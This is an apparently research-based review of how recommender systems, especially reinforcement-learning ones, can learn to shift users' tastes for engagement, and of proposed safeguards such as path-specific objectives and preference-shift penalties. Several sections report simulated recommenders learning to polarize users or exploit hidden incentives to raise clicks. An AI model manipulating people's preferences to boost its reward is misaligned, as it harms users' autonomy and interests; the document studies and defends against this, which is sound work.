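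The measure is also questionable. For an individual, the Gini coefficient measures how unequally she divides her consumption among the items she has tried. A listener who has played two artists ten times each scores 0, which indicates the greatest possible diversity. If she then plays one song by a third artist, her score rises to 0.29, which counts as a loss of diversity.

Barlacchi and colleagues call their rule for users' own choices a "structured null model", and it includes no psychological account of how tastes change. The simulations are therefore a useful control, because they show that consumption can narrow and customers can become more alike without tastes responding to anything.

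Field experiments have had conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite one by Lee and Hosanagar that found the paradox. At Netflix, better recommendations made viewing less concentrated, and moderately popular titles gained, though earlier researchers had expected them to lose. Aridor and colleagues argue that the effect on concentration depends on how advanced the recommender is. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that personalized recommendations on Spotify made each user's consumption less varied and made users less alike, both the opposite of the paradox. The recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own, which could mean that their tastes changed or only that they discovered new content.

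## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift their users

The recommenders in these models shift people's tastes as a side effect of showing them things. A system that plans ahead may learn to shift tastes because that increases clicks.

Such systems usually rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the recommender observes a state (such as the user's history), takes an action (a recommendation) and receives a reward, for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts its policy to increase the total

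r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.999, a click thirty steps away counts 97 percent as much as a click now. A system's *horizon* is the number of future steps it takes into account. A *myopic* system, with γ = 0, counts only the next one. An ordinary ranking model, which predicts how the user will respond to each item and shows the best one, is myopic too.

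Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post annoys her and raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, up to a maximum of 75 percent. If the system shows her thirty left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, it gets only 0.7 clicks from those, but about 17 from the 23 left-wing posts that follow. A myopic system would never show the first right-wing post, because it gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would, but it also adds 0.04 clicks to each later left-wing post, which makes up the loss after eight of them.

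This is an *influence incentive*, meaning that the system scores best by changing the user's preferences. The system only has to learn which sequences of posts get more clicks. It doesn't need to represent her opinions or its effect on them.

### A training method that exposes the incentive

Avoiding this problem by making a system myopic is harder than it sounds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms whose outputs change the data they later receive, an effect called *auto-induced distributional shift*. A recommender can cause this shift by changing what its users are interested in. It can also drive away the users it predicts badly, which improves its average accuracy without changing anyone's preferences.

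A system can have an incentive that it cannot learn to act on. For example, a myopic recommender might gain a lot from shifting its users, but its training gives it no credit for those gains. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and show that a seemingly harmless change to the training can let the system learn to act on it.

In the first experiment, a program played a game against its own previous move, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the program half a point immediately but adds a full point to the next round, so a program that counts only the current round (γ = 0) should always defect. With ordinary training, such programs almost always learned to do so.

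The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy is still myopic, but selection among the copies also responds to the later effects of their choices. Suppose five copies all cooperate until one starts to defect. It scores half a point more than the others in that round, so the method copies it. But the defectors soon score lower because of their own earlier defections, and within a few rounds the method has replaced them with cooperators.

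The standard Q-learning algorithm, set to be fully myopic, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even without population-based training. It rarely changed its action, so in its data cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection. As a result, it estimated that cooperating was about as good as defecting. This is a warning, but it isn't a typical result, because it happened only with starting conditions that favoured it.

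The recommendation environment in the same paper has ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. The more she likes the top article, the more often users of her type visit later. Her interest in that type of article also rises, whether or not she liked it, at the expense of her other interests. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks and does not plan ahead.

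Krueger and colleagues trained twenty such networks, each with its own copy of the user population. In half the trials, population-based training replaced the least accurate networks every ten steps. This made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps the users were usually all of a single type.

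Some of this drift could be due to better recommendations, since a more accurate system shows people more of what they already like. But among networks with the same accuracy, those from population-based training shifted their users more when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. Users would have drifted under any recommender, because the researchers built drift into the environment. The training method affected how much they drifted, even though the objective was always prediction accuracy.

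The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, in which the copies rotate through each other's environments. A copy that cooperates then benefits the next copy and gains no advantage over it. In the game, this brought behaviour close to that seen under ordinary training. It did not work in the recommendation environment, where the twenty user populations grew apart and networks kept moving to users with different tastes.

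Companies may recreate this problem without population-based training. If engineers test two versions of a myopic recommender for several weeks and keep the one that brings more users back, they select for long-term effects that neither version was trained to produce.

### From recommendation to opinion to click

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) locates the incentive to shift users with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for a recommender would have an arrow from each recommendation to the recorded state (such as the user's recent clicks) and another from the state to the reward.

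Users with the same click history can have different interests. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are students who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable, θ, for the opinions and interests that affect what a user does next. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to θ, because what people read may change those interests.

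The system can now earn reward from clicks in two ways. The intended way is to recommend something the user already likes, which she then clicks. The other is to make a recommendation that changes her opinions, which leads to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second *user tampering*.

They distinguish tampering that a system could learn from tampering that it has learned. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect θ and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A system may not exploit learnable tampering, because it has too little data or settles on another policy.

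The second definition is very broad. Suppose listeners tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a week. A system that learns this will play the song less often than one trained on listeners who never tire. By this definition, the system exploits user tampering, although most listeners would be grateful. The definition identifies policies that take the user's response into account, but we still have to decide which of them are harmful.

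### Thirty recommendations

To see whether an algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and gave the recommender thirty recommendations with each. Every recommendation is a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
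| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75 percent. Right-wing users' chances of clicking on right-wing posts change in the same way when they see left-wing posts. The centrist's chances never change.

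The recommender sees only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Commercial systems tend to use "deep" versions, in which a neural network makes these estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler version because, with enough training, it is guaranteed to approach the best policy.

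With left-wing users, the learned policy has three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the thirty posts, it mostly shows left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses reveal what kind of user it has. In the second quarter, it mostly shows right-wing posts, which these users rarely click on but which make them more partisan. In the second half, it mostly shows left-wing posts, which get the clicks. With right-wing users, it does the reverse. It mostly shows the centrist user what that user liked at the start, which is good evidence that it shows partisans opposing posts because of the effect on them. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

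Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy's rewards with those of two other recommenders. The first picks sources at random and would get about 6 clicks from the strong-left user if her tastes stayed fixed. The second picks at random for the first ten posts and then always shows the source with the highest click rate so far, like a simple *bandit* algorithm (one that learns which option gives the most reward without planning ahead). This second recommender got about as much reward as the learned policy.

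The researchers find this result worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the polarizing policy, although a much less manipulative one did about as well. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by ruling out such policies. The bandit-like recommender also polarizes partisans, though by accident, because about three of the first ten posts it shows them come from the other side. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the learned policy's reward comes from polarization.

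A more serious limitation is that Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to polarize in response to recommendations. An algorithm guaranteed to approach the best policy will learn to exploit that response if the gain in reward is large enough. The result proves that an incentive to polarize users can exist and that a standard algorithm can learn to act on it without being given any information about opinions. It is not evidence that any deployed recommender does so, and the researchers acknowledge that their environment is far simpler than a real platform.

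Real users may not respond this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. But in the mock-YouTube experiments, recommendations with more videos from the other side did not make people detectably more partisan than slanted recommendations did.

The effect would also be harder to detect on a real platform. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in a Google study titled *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, note that a single recommendation is only weakly and noisily connected to whether a user comes back, so they look for short-term behaviour that predicts return visits and can serve as a training signal instead. Still, a platform with hundreds of millions of users has enough data to find very small effects, so noise alone does little to stop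 a recommender from learning to shift its users.

### How far ahead do real platforms look?

A recommender can learn a strategy like this only if its training rewards later engagement, and many systems aren't trained that way. X's For You feed, for example, ranks posts by how users are likely to respond immediately. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), training on short-term engagement is common in the industry, and *RecoMind* (2025) describes switching to reinforcement learning as costly and risky. But several large platforms have switched for at least part of their systems.

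Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a reinforcement learning recommender at YouTube. It chose among millions of videos to maximize discounted future reward, based on signals such as clicks and watch time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case of reinforcement learning in a mature recommender, but adds that the system controlled only which videos entered the ranking process, not the final page.

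How YouTube trained this system affects what it could have learned. The engineers couldn't let it practise freely on real users, so they trained it on logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. They gave each logged recommendation a weight,

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π is the new system's probability of recommending video a in state s, and β is the old systems' probability. A video that the new system would show twice as often gets a weight of 2. An exact correction would also multiply in the weights of all later recommendations, but such products vary wildly, so the engineers left them out.

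The system therefore credits a recommendation with whatever watch time followed it under the old recommenders. It could learn to favour videos that leave people watching more afterwards, and some of those videos might do so by changing people's tastes. It would have more trouble learning to polarize users first and exploit this later, unless the old recommenders already tended to follow polarizing videos with ones that exploited the change. This describes YouTube's system in 2018, which may have changed since.

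*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports that Facebook replaced an older system for some push notifications with reinforcement learning. The new system estimates the long-term value of sending each candidate notification and of dropping it, and sends the notification if the first value exceeds the second by enough. Its reward rises with the user's later activity on Facebook and falls with each notification sent. Such a system could learn to get people into the habit of checking Facebook, but it does not choose the posts in their feeds.

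However, reinforcement learning doesn't always involve a long horizon. *ConnectionMind* (2026), a paper on recommendation at Meta, also uses it, but rewards the system for finding items already recorded as good matches for the user. The system therefore gains no reward from changing what the user will do next month.

The best-documented recent cases come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day on it. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) reports that Kuaishou had fully launched a system trained to bring users back to the app, and had been running it for a long time. Another system is designed to maximize the lifelong value of the relationship between a user and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation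 Systems* (2025) reports that Kuaishou gave it to 20 percent of users of the short-video feed in November and December 2024, and that it increased watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent.

Kuaishou has also deployed OneRec, a single generative model that can replace its multi-stage recommender. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning aligns the model with user preferences, and reports up to 1.24 percent more time in the app. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the next version increased likes, follows and comments, but that views of new videos with little viewing data fell by 45 percent in the main app and 37 percent in a lighter version. In August 2026, *SWIM* (2026) reported a week-long test on 5 percent of main-feed traffic. Its method learns from whole sessions to choose among about 70 candidate lists of videos, and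 it raised time in the app by 0.351 percent.

Other platforms are moving in the same direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest tested a method that rewards its recommender for what users do after their immediate response. The test ran on 1.5 percent of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. *Impatient Bandits* describes a "stickiness" model at Spotify that forecasts how strong a habit of listening to an item a user will form. The rationale is that recommendations serve people in the long run by helping them form such habits, so changing what users do is part of the aim. That may be welcome if the habit is a weekly podcast they enjoy, but the forecast would be just as high for a habit they regret.

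There is good evidence that large platforms optimize for effects that appear days or weeks after a recommendation, but the published measures can't show whether their systems have learned to get those effects by shifting preferences. Users who return more often may have found better videos, or may have come to want different ones. *xMTF* (2025) uses daily watch time to measure long-term satisfaction. Daily watch time covers a longer period than immediate engagement, but it is no better as a proxy for satisfaction.

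A platform could test whether its long-horizon recommender shifts users' preferences by identifying recommendations that a myopic version would not make and withholding them from a random half of users. It could then offer everyone the same menu and compare what the two groups choose.

### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

Designers can try to remove the reward for influencing users rather than shorten the system's planning horizon. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify how it should be and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Farquhar and colleagues want the system to gain nothing from changing these beliefs, which avoids having to specify what users ought to believe.

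A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward that reaches the system along permitted paths in the causal diagram. To score a recommendation, the designer calculates the reward that would follow if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. The recommendation then gets no credit for clicks that come from changing those preferences.

Their simplest example involves an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round brings a reward of 1 and the short way brings 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into the river, which brings no reward in itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way to get the reward of 10.

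With a path-specific objective, the designer scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. The short way earns nothing even if the agent barges the person aside, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short way. It responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them.

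The same calculation would stop the system from showing the left-wing user the opening run of right-wing posts. Each of those posts would still bring in 0.3 fewer clicks, but the system would score later left-wing posts as if she still clicked on 40 percent of them. If she moved further left because of something that happened at work, the system could still adapt.

The designer has to choose how preferences develop by default, which is the problem of the natural shift again. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, assuming some rule for how preferences change on their own, or holding them fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system relying on a fixed model of a user's preferences may go on showing her very little politics even after she develops an interest in it on her own. Updating the model before each decision would avoid this, but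 the model would also absorb any changes that earlier recommendations had caused.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in Krueger and colleagues' recommendation environment. Population-based training chose which networks to copy by scoring them using the default preferences rather than the preferences their users had developed. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in users' interests, kept accuracy about the same, and added less than 15 percent to training time. The mix of users changed as fast as before, which the researchers intended because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. Context swapping at first reduced the drift by slowing learning, but eventually it made the networks more accurate and the drift larger.

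None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in this environment always become more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more, since they show people the same topics more often. A path-specific objective removes the reward for shifting users but does not penalize shifts that happen anyway. It therefore makes a system safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. This condition fails in their example, where the content that most interests a user, given her current views, may also radicalize her.

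Applying the method to real users would be difficult. The designer needs a causal diagram, some way to observe or infer preferences, and a model of how preferences change. Over more than one step, experiments generally can't measure the required effect, because it combines what a user does after one recommendation with the preferences she would have had after another, and nobody can observe both in the same person. The designer can compute the effect in a simulation, but its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

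### A module that discourages long sessions

Another approach adds a second objective that opposes the first. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) combine two modules in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. One gets +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it. The other gets +1 when she avoids content and −1 when she uses the app for a long time.

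Their simulated users choose partly by habit and partly by planning. If Q_MB is the value that planning assigns to an action and Q_MF is the value that habit assigns to it, the user acts on

Q = βQ_MB + (1 − β)Q_MF

so a user with a low β is mostly driven by habit. A short visit to the app has a 50 percent chance of turning into a long one, which can have unpleasant aftereffects. The researchers also varied how much of the content was addictive, and ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user.

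They compared this design with a recommender made of two engagement modules. With that recommender, most users who saw mainly addictive content developed addiction-like behaviour, repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over better long-term ones. Users who saw mainly non-addictive content gradually left the platform. Few users settled into a balance between the app and healthier activities.

Adding the discouraging module reduced addiction, but many users then stopped using the app, which a company would be unlikely to accept. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped. The best version used *paired training*, which updated both modules after every interaction. Addiction then fell substantially for all kinds of users, and more of them kept using the app in a balanced way. The approach also worked with sixteen items instead of four, although some addiction persisted in difficult conditions.

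Livella and colleagues decided in advance which content was addictive and when a session counted as excessive, but a real platform would have to infer both. The method also targets overuse rather than changes in taste. Neither module plans ahead, and the engagement module still earns its reward whenever users accept a recommendation, regardless of why they wanted it. If a recommender could change Nadia's tastes in twenty minutes a day, a module that discouraged long sessions would not prevent it.

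## Estimating preference shifts before deployment and penalizing them

A company that wants to stop a recommender from changing Nadia's tastes in ways she wouldn't want first has to find out how it changes them, preferably before releasing it to millions of people. Carroll and colleagues propose using a platform's existing logs to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, and comparing the predicted shifts with others that the company considers reasonably safe. The company can then train the recommender to suit the preferences users would have after the safe shifts, as well as the preferences it produces.

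### Inferring preferences from clicks

A log contains the slates (lists of recommended items) that a user saw and the items she chose, but not her preferences. As before, u_t stands for her preferences at time t, x_t for the item she chooses, and x_t·u_t for how much she values it. Carroll and colleagues call x_t·u_t "engagement", although no platform can record it directly.

To get from choices to preferences, they assume a *choice model*, a rule for how likely a user is to pick each item given what she prefers:

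Pr(user picks x) ∝ (share of the slate that x takes up) × e^(β x·u)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) sets how reliably the user picks what she values most. Suppose half of Nadia's slate is cooking videos, which she values at 0.8, and half is football, which she values at 0.2. She picks cooking 65 percent of the time if β is 1 and 92 percent of the time if β is 4.

A transformer (a neural network that processes sequences) learns from the logs how preferences change. This is the method's main advantage over the simulations in which researchers wrote that rule themselves. Given the slates and choices so far, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses this distribution to predict what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices users actually made, so the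 logs don't need to record users' preferences.

The company can then simulate a new recommender. The recommender picks a slate, the network and the choice model predict what the user will choose, and a random draw from this prediction becomes her simulated choice. The simulation adds both the slate and the choice to her history, then repeats these steps. Averaging the results of many such simulations gives an estimate of where her preferences would end up.

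This only predicts what would happen from now on, and the old recommender may already have changed Nadia's preferences. A second network therefore infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third simulates how they would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning. In the researchers' tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary predictions.

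All the predictions become less reliable if the new recommender leads to histories unlike those in the logs. Carroll and colleagues hope that the logs of real platforms, which have used many different recommenders over the years, will be varied enough.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

A company that can predict a shift still needs a way to judge whether it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues choose some ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be particularly harmful, call them *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. They do not try to define good shifts. Their first baseline is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because it makes any change suspect. The second is the preferences she would form under random recommendations, which they use as a stand-in for the natural shift.

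They measure how far a recommender π departs from a baseline with this formula:

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t^π − x_t·u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user picks under recommender π, u_t^π represents her preferences under π, and u_t^safe represents the preferences she would have at the same time under the safe shift. E averages over chance, and Σ_t sums over time steps. D is therefore the extra value the user places on her choices because her preferences differ from the safe ones.

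The reader in the earlier example initially values dry reporting at 6 and sensational stories at 5. After a month of sensational stories, she values them at 9, so each one she reads then adds 9 − 5 = 4 to the distance from her initial preferences. After a month of dry reporting, she values it at 8, so each article she reads then adds only 8 − 6 = 2.

The penalized objective starts with the total value by the user's current preferences and subtracts the two distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu):

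Σ_t E[x_t·u_t^π] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random)

Both distances contain the term x_t·u_t^π, so the expression simplifies. If the two weights add up to less than 1, maximizing it is the same as maximizing

Σ_t E[x_t·u_t^π + ν₁′ x_t·u_0 + ν₂′ x_t·u_t^rnd]

The first term is the item's value by the user's current preferences, the second is its value by her initial preferences, u_0, and the third is its value by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. The new weights, ν₁′ and ν₂′, are the old ones divided by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂. Carroll and colleagues weight all three terms equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

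Suppose random recommendations would have left the reader valuing dry reporting at 7 and sensational stories at 5. A sensational story at the end of the month then scores 9 + 5 + 5 = 19, and a dry article scores 8 + 6 + 7 = 21. The sensational feed scored higher, 9 to 8, when we judged each feed by the preferences it produced, but it now scores lower.

Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as hedging their bets, because they don't think any one of the three terms captures what is good for the user. (The third term alone would resemble a path-specific objective.)

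D is zero if a user's preferences change without affecting how much she values the items she picks, and negative if she values them less than she would have under the safe shift, so it is not strictly a distance. The objective therefore penalizes making users fonder of what the recommender shows them, not preference change in general.

### A test on simulated users

Nobody can check estimated preferences against people's real preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle and calculates values as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, so no recommendation can score above 1. All the users start with preferences near 130 degrees.

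Over time, the users adopt preferences that would make them enjoy the feed they expect to get. They expect future feeds to resemble whatever is most common in the current one. This rule is adapted from work in economics and is not available to the estimation method.

The researchers made β depend on a user's preferences to give the recommender a reason to manipulate these users. β has one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. In the cooking video example, raising β from 1 to 4 increases the average value of Nadia's choices from 0.59 to 0.75, just because she picks the better video more often. A recommender can therefore gain by moving users from 130 to 270 degrees, where they are more predictable.

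Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender (γ = 0) and a reinforcement learning recommender that looks further ahead (γ = 0.99), each with and without the penalty. They first let the recommenders train directly on the simulated users, and calculated the scores using the true rule for how preferences change. These are the total scores per user, by each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
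|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences, compared with 5.71 for the myopic system. It scored only −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences, compared with 1.99 for the myopic system, so on balance it gave users nothing they had originally wanted. It moved most users' preferences into one small region of the circle. The myopic system shifted them the same way, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other peak.

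With the penalty, reinforcement learning scored 6.21 by initial preferences and 5.28 by current ones. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is 30 percent below 7.49 and 8 percent below the score of the ordinary myopic system. Platforms such as Kuaishou count gains of a fraction of a percent as successes, so few companies would volunteer for a loss this large. The loss might be much smaller on a real platform, because the researchers designed this simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

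The penalized recommender was trained to maximize this sum, so its high sum is expected. The myopic system also has a higher sum than unpenalized reinforcement learning, which is more informative because neither was trained to maximize it. This matches the researchers' judgement, from plots of the users' preferences, that unpenalized reinforcement learning had the more worrying effect.

The last row of the table also shows a drawback. Users of the penalized recommender valued its recommendations at 5.28 by their current preferences, but would have valued them at 6.21 by their initial ones. The distance from the initial preferences is therefore 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which the objective counts as a bonus. The recommender apparently kept serving the users' old tastes after those tastes had changed. A real user might find such a feed out of date.

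### When the system has to learn how users change

A real company would not know the true rule, so the next test used a learned one. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten recommendations each, and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. They then used the learned model to estimate the scores, and also as a set of artificial users on which to train new recommenders. The table gives the sum of the three scores for reinforcement learning:

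| Recommender | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| With penalty | Simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommenders beat the unpenalized ones by a wide margin in both columns, so a company with only the estimates would have correctly chosen a penalized recommender. The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on the learned model. Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the order of the recommenders. This is true when comparing penalized recommenders with unpenalized ones, but the estimates reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders.

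A more serious problem is that the estimates were too high for the unpenalized recommenders, by 2.6 and 3.8 points, and slightly too low for the penalized ones. The unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model scored −1.83 when judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, but the method estimated +1.48. The method was least accurate for the recommenders that shifted users' preferences most, which are the ones it is meant to detect. This is probably because those recommenders produced histories unlike the training data. The method still detected the manipulation here because it was blatant, but it might miss subtler manipulation.

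The training data were also unusually helpful. In half of the histories, the recommender showed the random baseline's even mix of content 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of all recommendations in the data came from the baseline that the method had to predict. Most platforms recommend very little at random, so their logs would contain much less information about that baseline.

### The assumed choice model

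If Nadia picks cooking videos 65 percent of the time from evenly mixed slates, the choice model implies that she values them about 0.6 more than football with β at 1, but only about 0.15 more with β at 4. Carroll and colleagues say that some assumption about how preferences lead to choices is almost necessary, because otherwise the method would have to learn this from the same clicks it uses to learn how preferences change. The alternative is to predict only behaviour and base the penalty on that, without measuring preferences.

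The researchers tested what happens if the assumption is wrong by giving the method incorrect values of β around the circle. It still estimated users' preferences almost as well as exact calculations that used the true rule for how preferences change. Larger errors in β worsened both these estimates and the predictions of users' choices. A company can compare the predicted choices with real clicks and use the differences to improve its choice model.

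This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The incorrect model still had the right form, and the users still chose according to what they valued. None of them tapped on bright thumbnails or whatever came first. Two choice models can also predict clicks equally well but imply different preferences, and then click data wouldn't show which model was wrong.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows theoretically that very mild errors in a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the preferences inferred from it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also shows that small errors can have arbitrarily bad consequences, but it identifies assumptions, which it considers reasonable, under which the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional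 to the error in the model. An imperfect choice model may therefore still be useful, but a company would need some reason to think that those assumptions hold for its users.

### Random feeds and welcome changes

The random baseline also influences users. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. In the simulation, the random feed also moved users toward 80 degrees, partly because they were adapting to the feed itself, but the method treats all of that movement as natural.

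A later paper that Carroll co-wrote, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), defines the natural development of preferences as what would happen if the system took no action. It acknowledges that this can be hard to define in practice, and argues that designers should then be especially careful about influence. It also criticizes using natural preferences as a standard, because people's natural development is not always good and a system judged by it gets no credit for helping them do better. The standard can also leave an incentive to influence people, because a person's natural preferences may favour something that a system can achieve only by changing that person.

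The penalty can also discourage changes that users would welcome. Ashton and Franklin, replying to Carroll and colleagues, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking. If a recommender helped the author who dislikes mushrooms to enjoy them, mushroom recipes would still score badly under that author's initial preferences, and probably under the natural ones. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless recommenders.

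Ashton and Franklin would rather have the system predict how a recommendation might change a user and ask for her consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. They note that a recommender could get around the consent requirement by changing which preferences she wants to have. An online forum post, *On Preference Manipulation in Reward Learning Processes*, suggests having a person review the predicted shift. The reviewer could see that a simulated user had become radicalized without watching the videos that caused it.

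Both proposals depend on predicting shifts, so they could use the estimation method without the penalty. Estimation seems the more promising half of the work, because a forecast that a new recommender would push most users toward the same taste can be useful to a company even if nobody agrees on what users' tastes should be.

### What has been tried on real users

No trial of the penalty on real users appears to have been published. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, for instance by acquiring new beliefs about the world, and say the method might need much more varied data to capture this. Unlike real users, who can close the app, their simulated users also had to choose something from every slate.

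Some later work returns to assumed rules. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) plans recommendations on the assumption that each item users consume pulls their tastes toward it at a given rate. *SimUSER* (2025) replaces the users with language models playing the part of film viewers. Fifty of these viewers scrolled through pages that contained only action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly selected films along the way. Their ratings of action and horror tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages, while their ratings of very different genres tended to fall. This resembles the mere-exposure effect in people, but a language model may give such answers only because its recent history is full of horror films, and the paper calls for further validation.

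The closest test with real people concerns the first few minutes on a music service. New users of YouTube Music see a list of artists and select those they like. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, trained simulated users on logs from an existing method of choosing which artists to show. They then predicted what would happen under a new method, and compared the predictions with a live experiment and with the results after launch. These are the changes relative to the old method, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

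| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the eventual results than the live experiment did, which is good evidence that old logs can predict how people will respond to a new policy. But the simulation predicted clicks in a single short session, during which the simulated users' taste in music stayed the same. The researchers inferred that taste from what people listened to in their first weeks on the service, and acknowledge that the service's recommendations somewhat influenced that listening.

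Hsu and colleagues also think they succeeded partly because the new method was not radically different from the old ones. A recommender that had learned to manipulate people might well be radically different, and the estimates by Carroll and colleagues were worst in that situation. To test these estimates properly, a platform could record its predicted shifts, try a new recommender on a random group of users, and then check the predictions by offering everyone the same menu.

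### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting a system's influence on preferences instead of penalizing it. They think AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so designers should restrict how much and how fast the systems do this. This limit is one of five constraints in their framework. Another requires that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would cover some cases where a user's beliefs change rather than her tastes.

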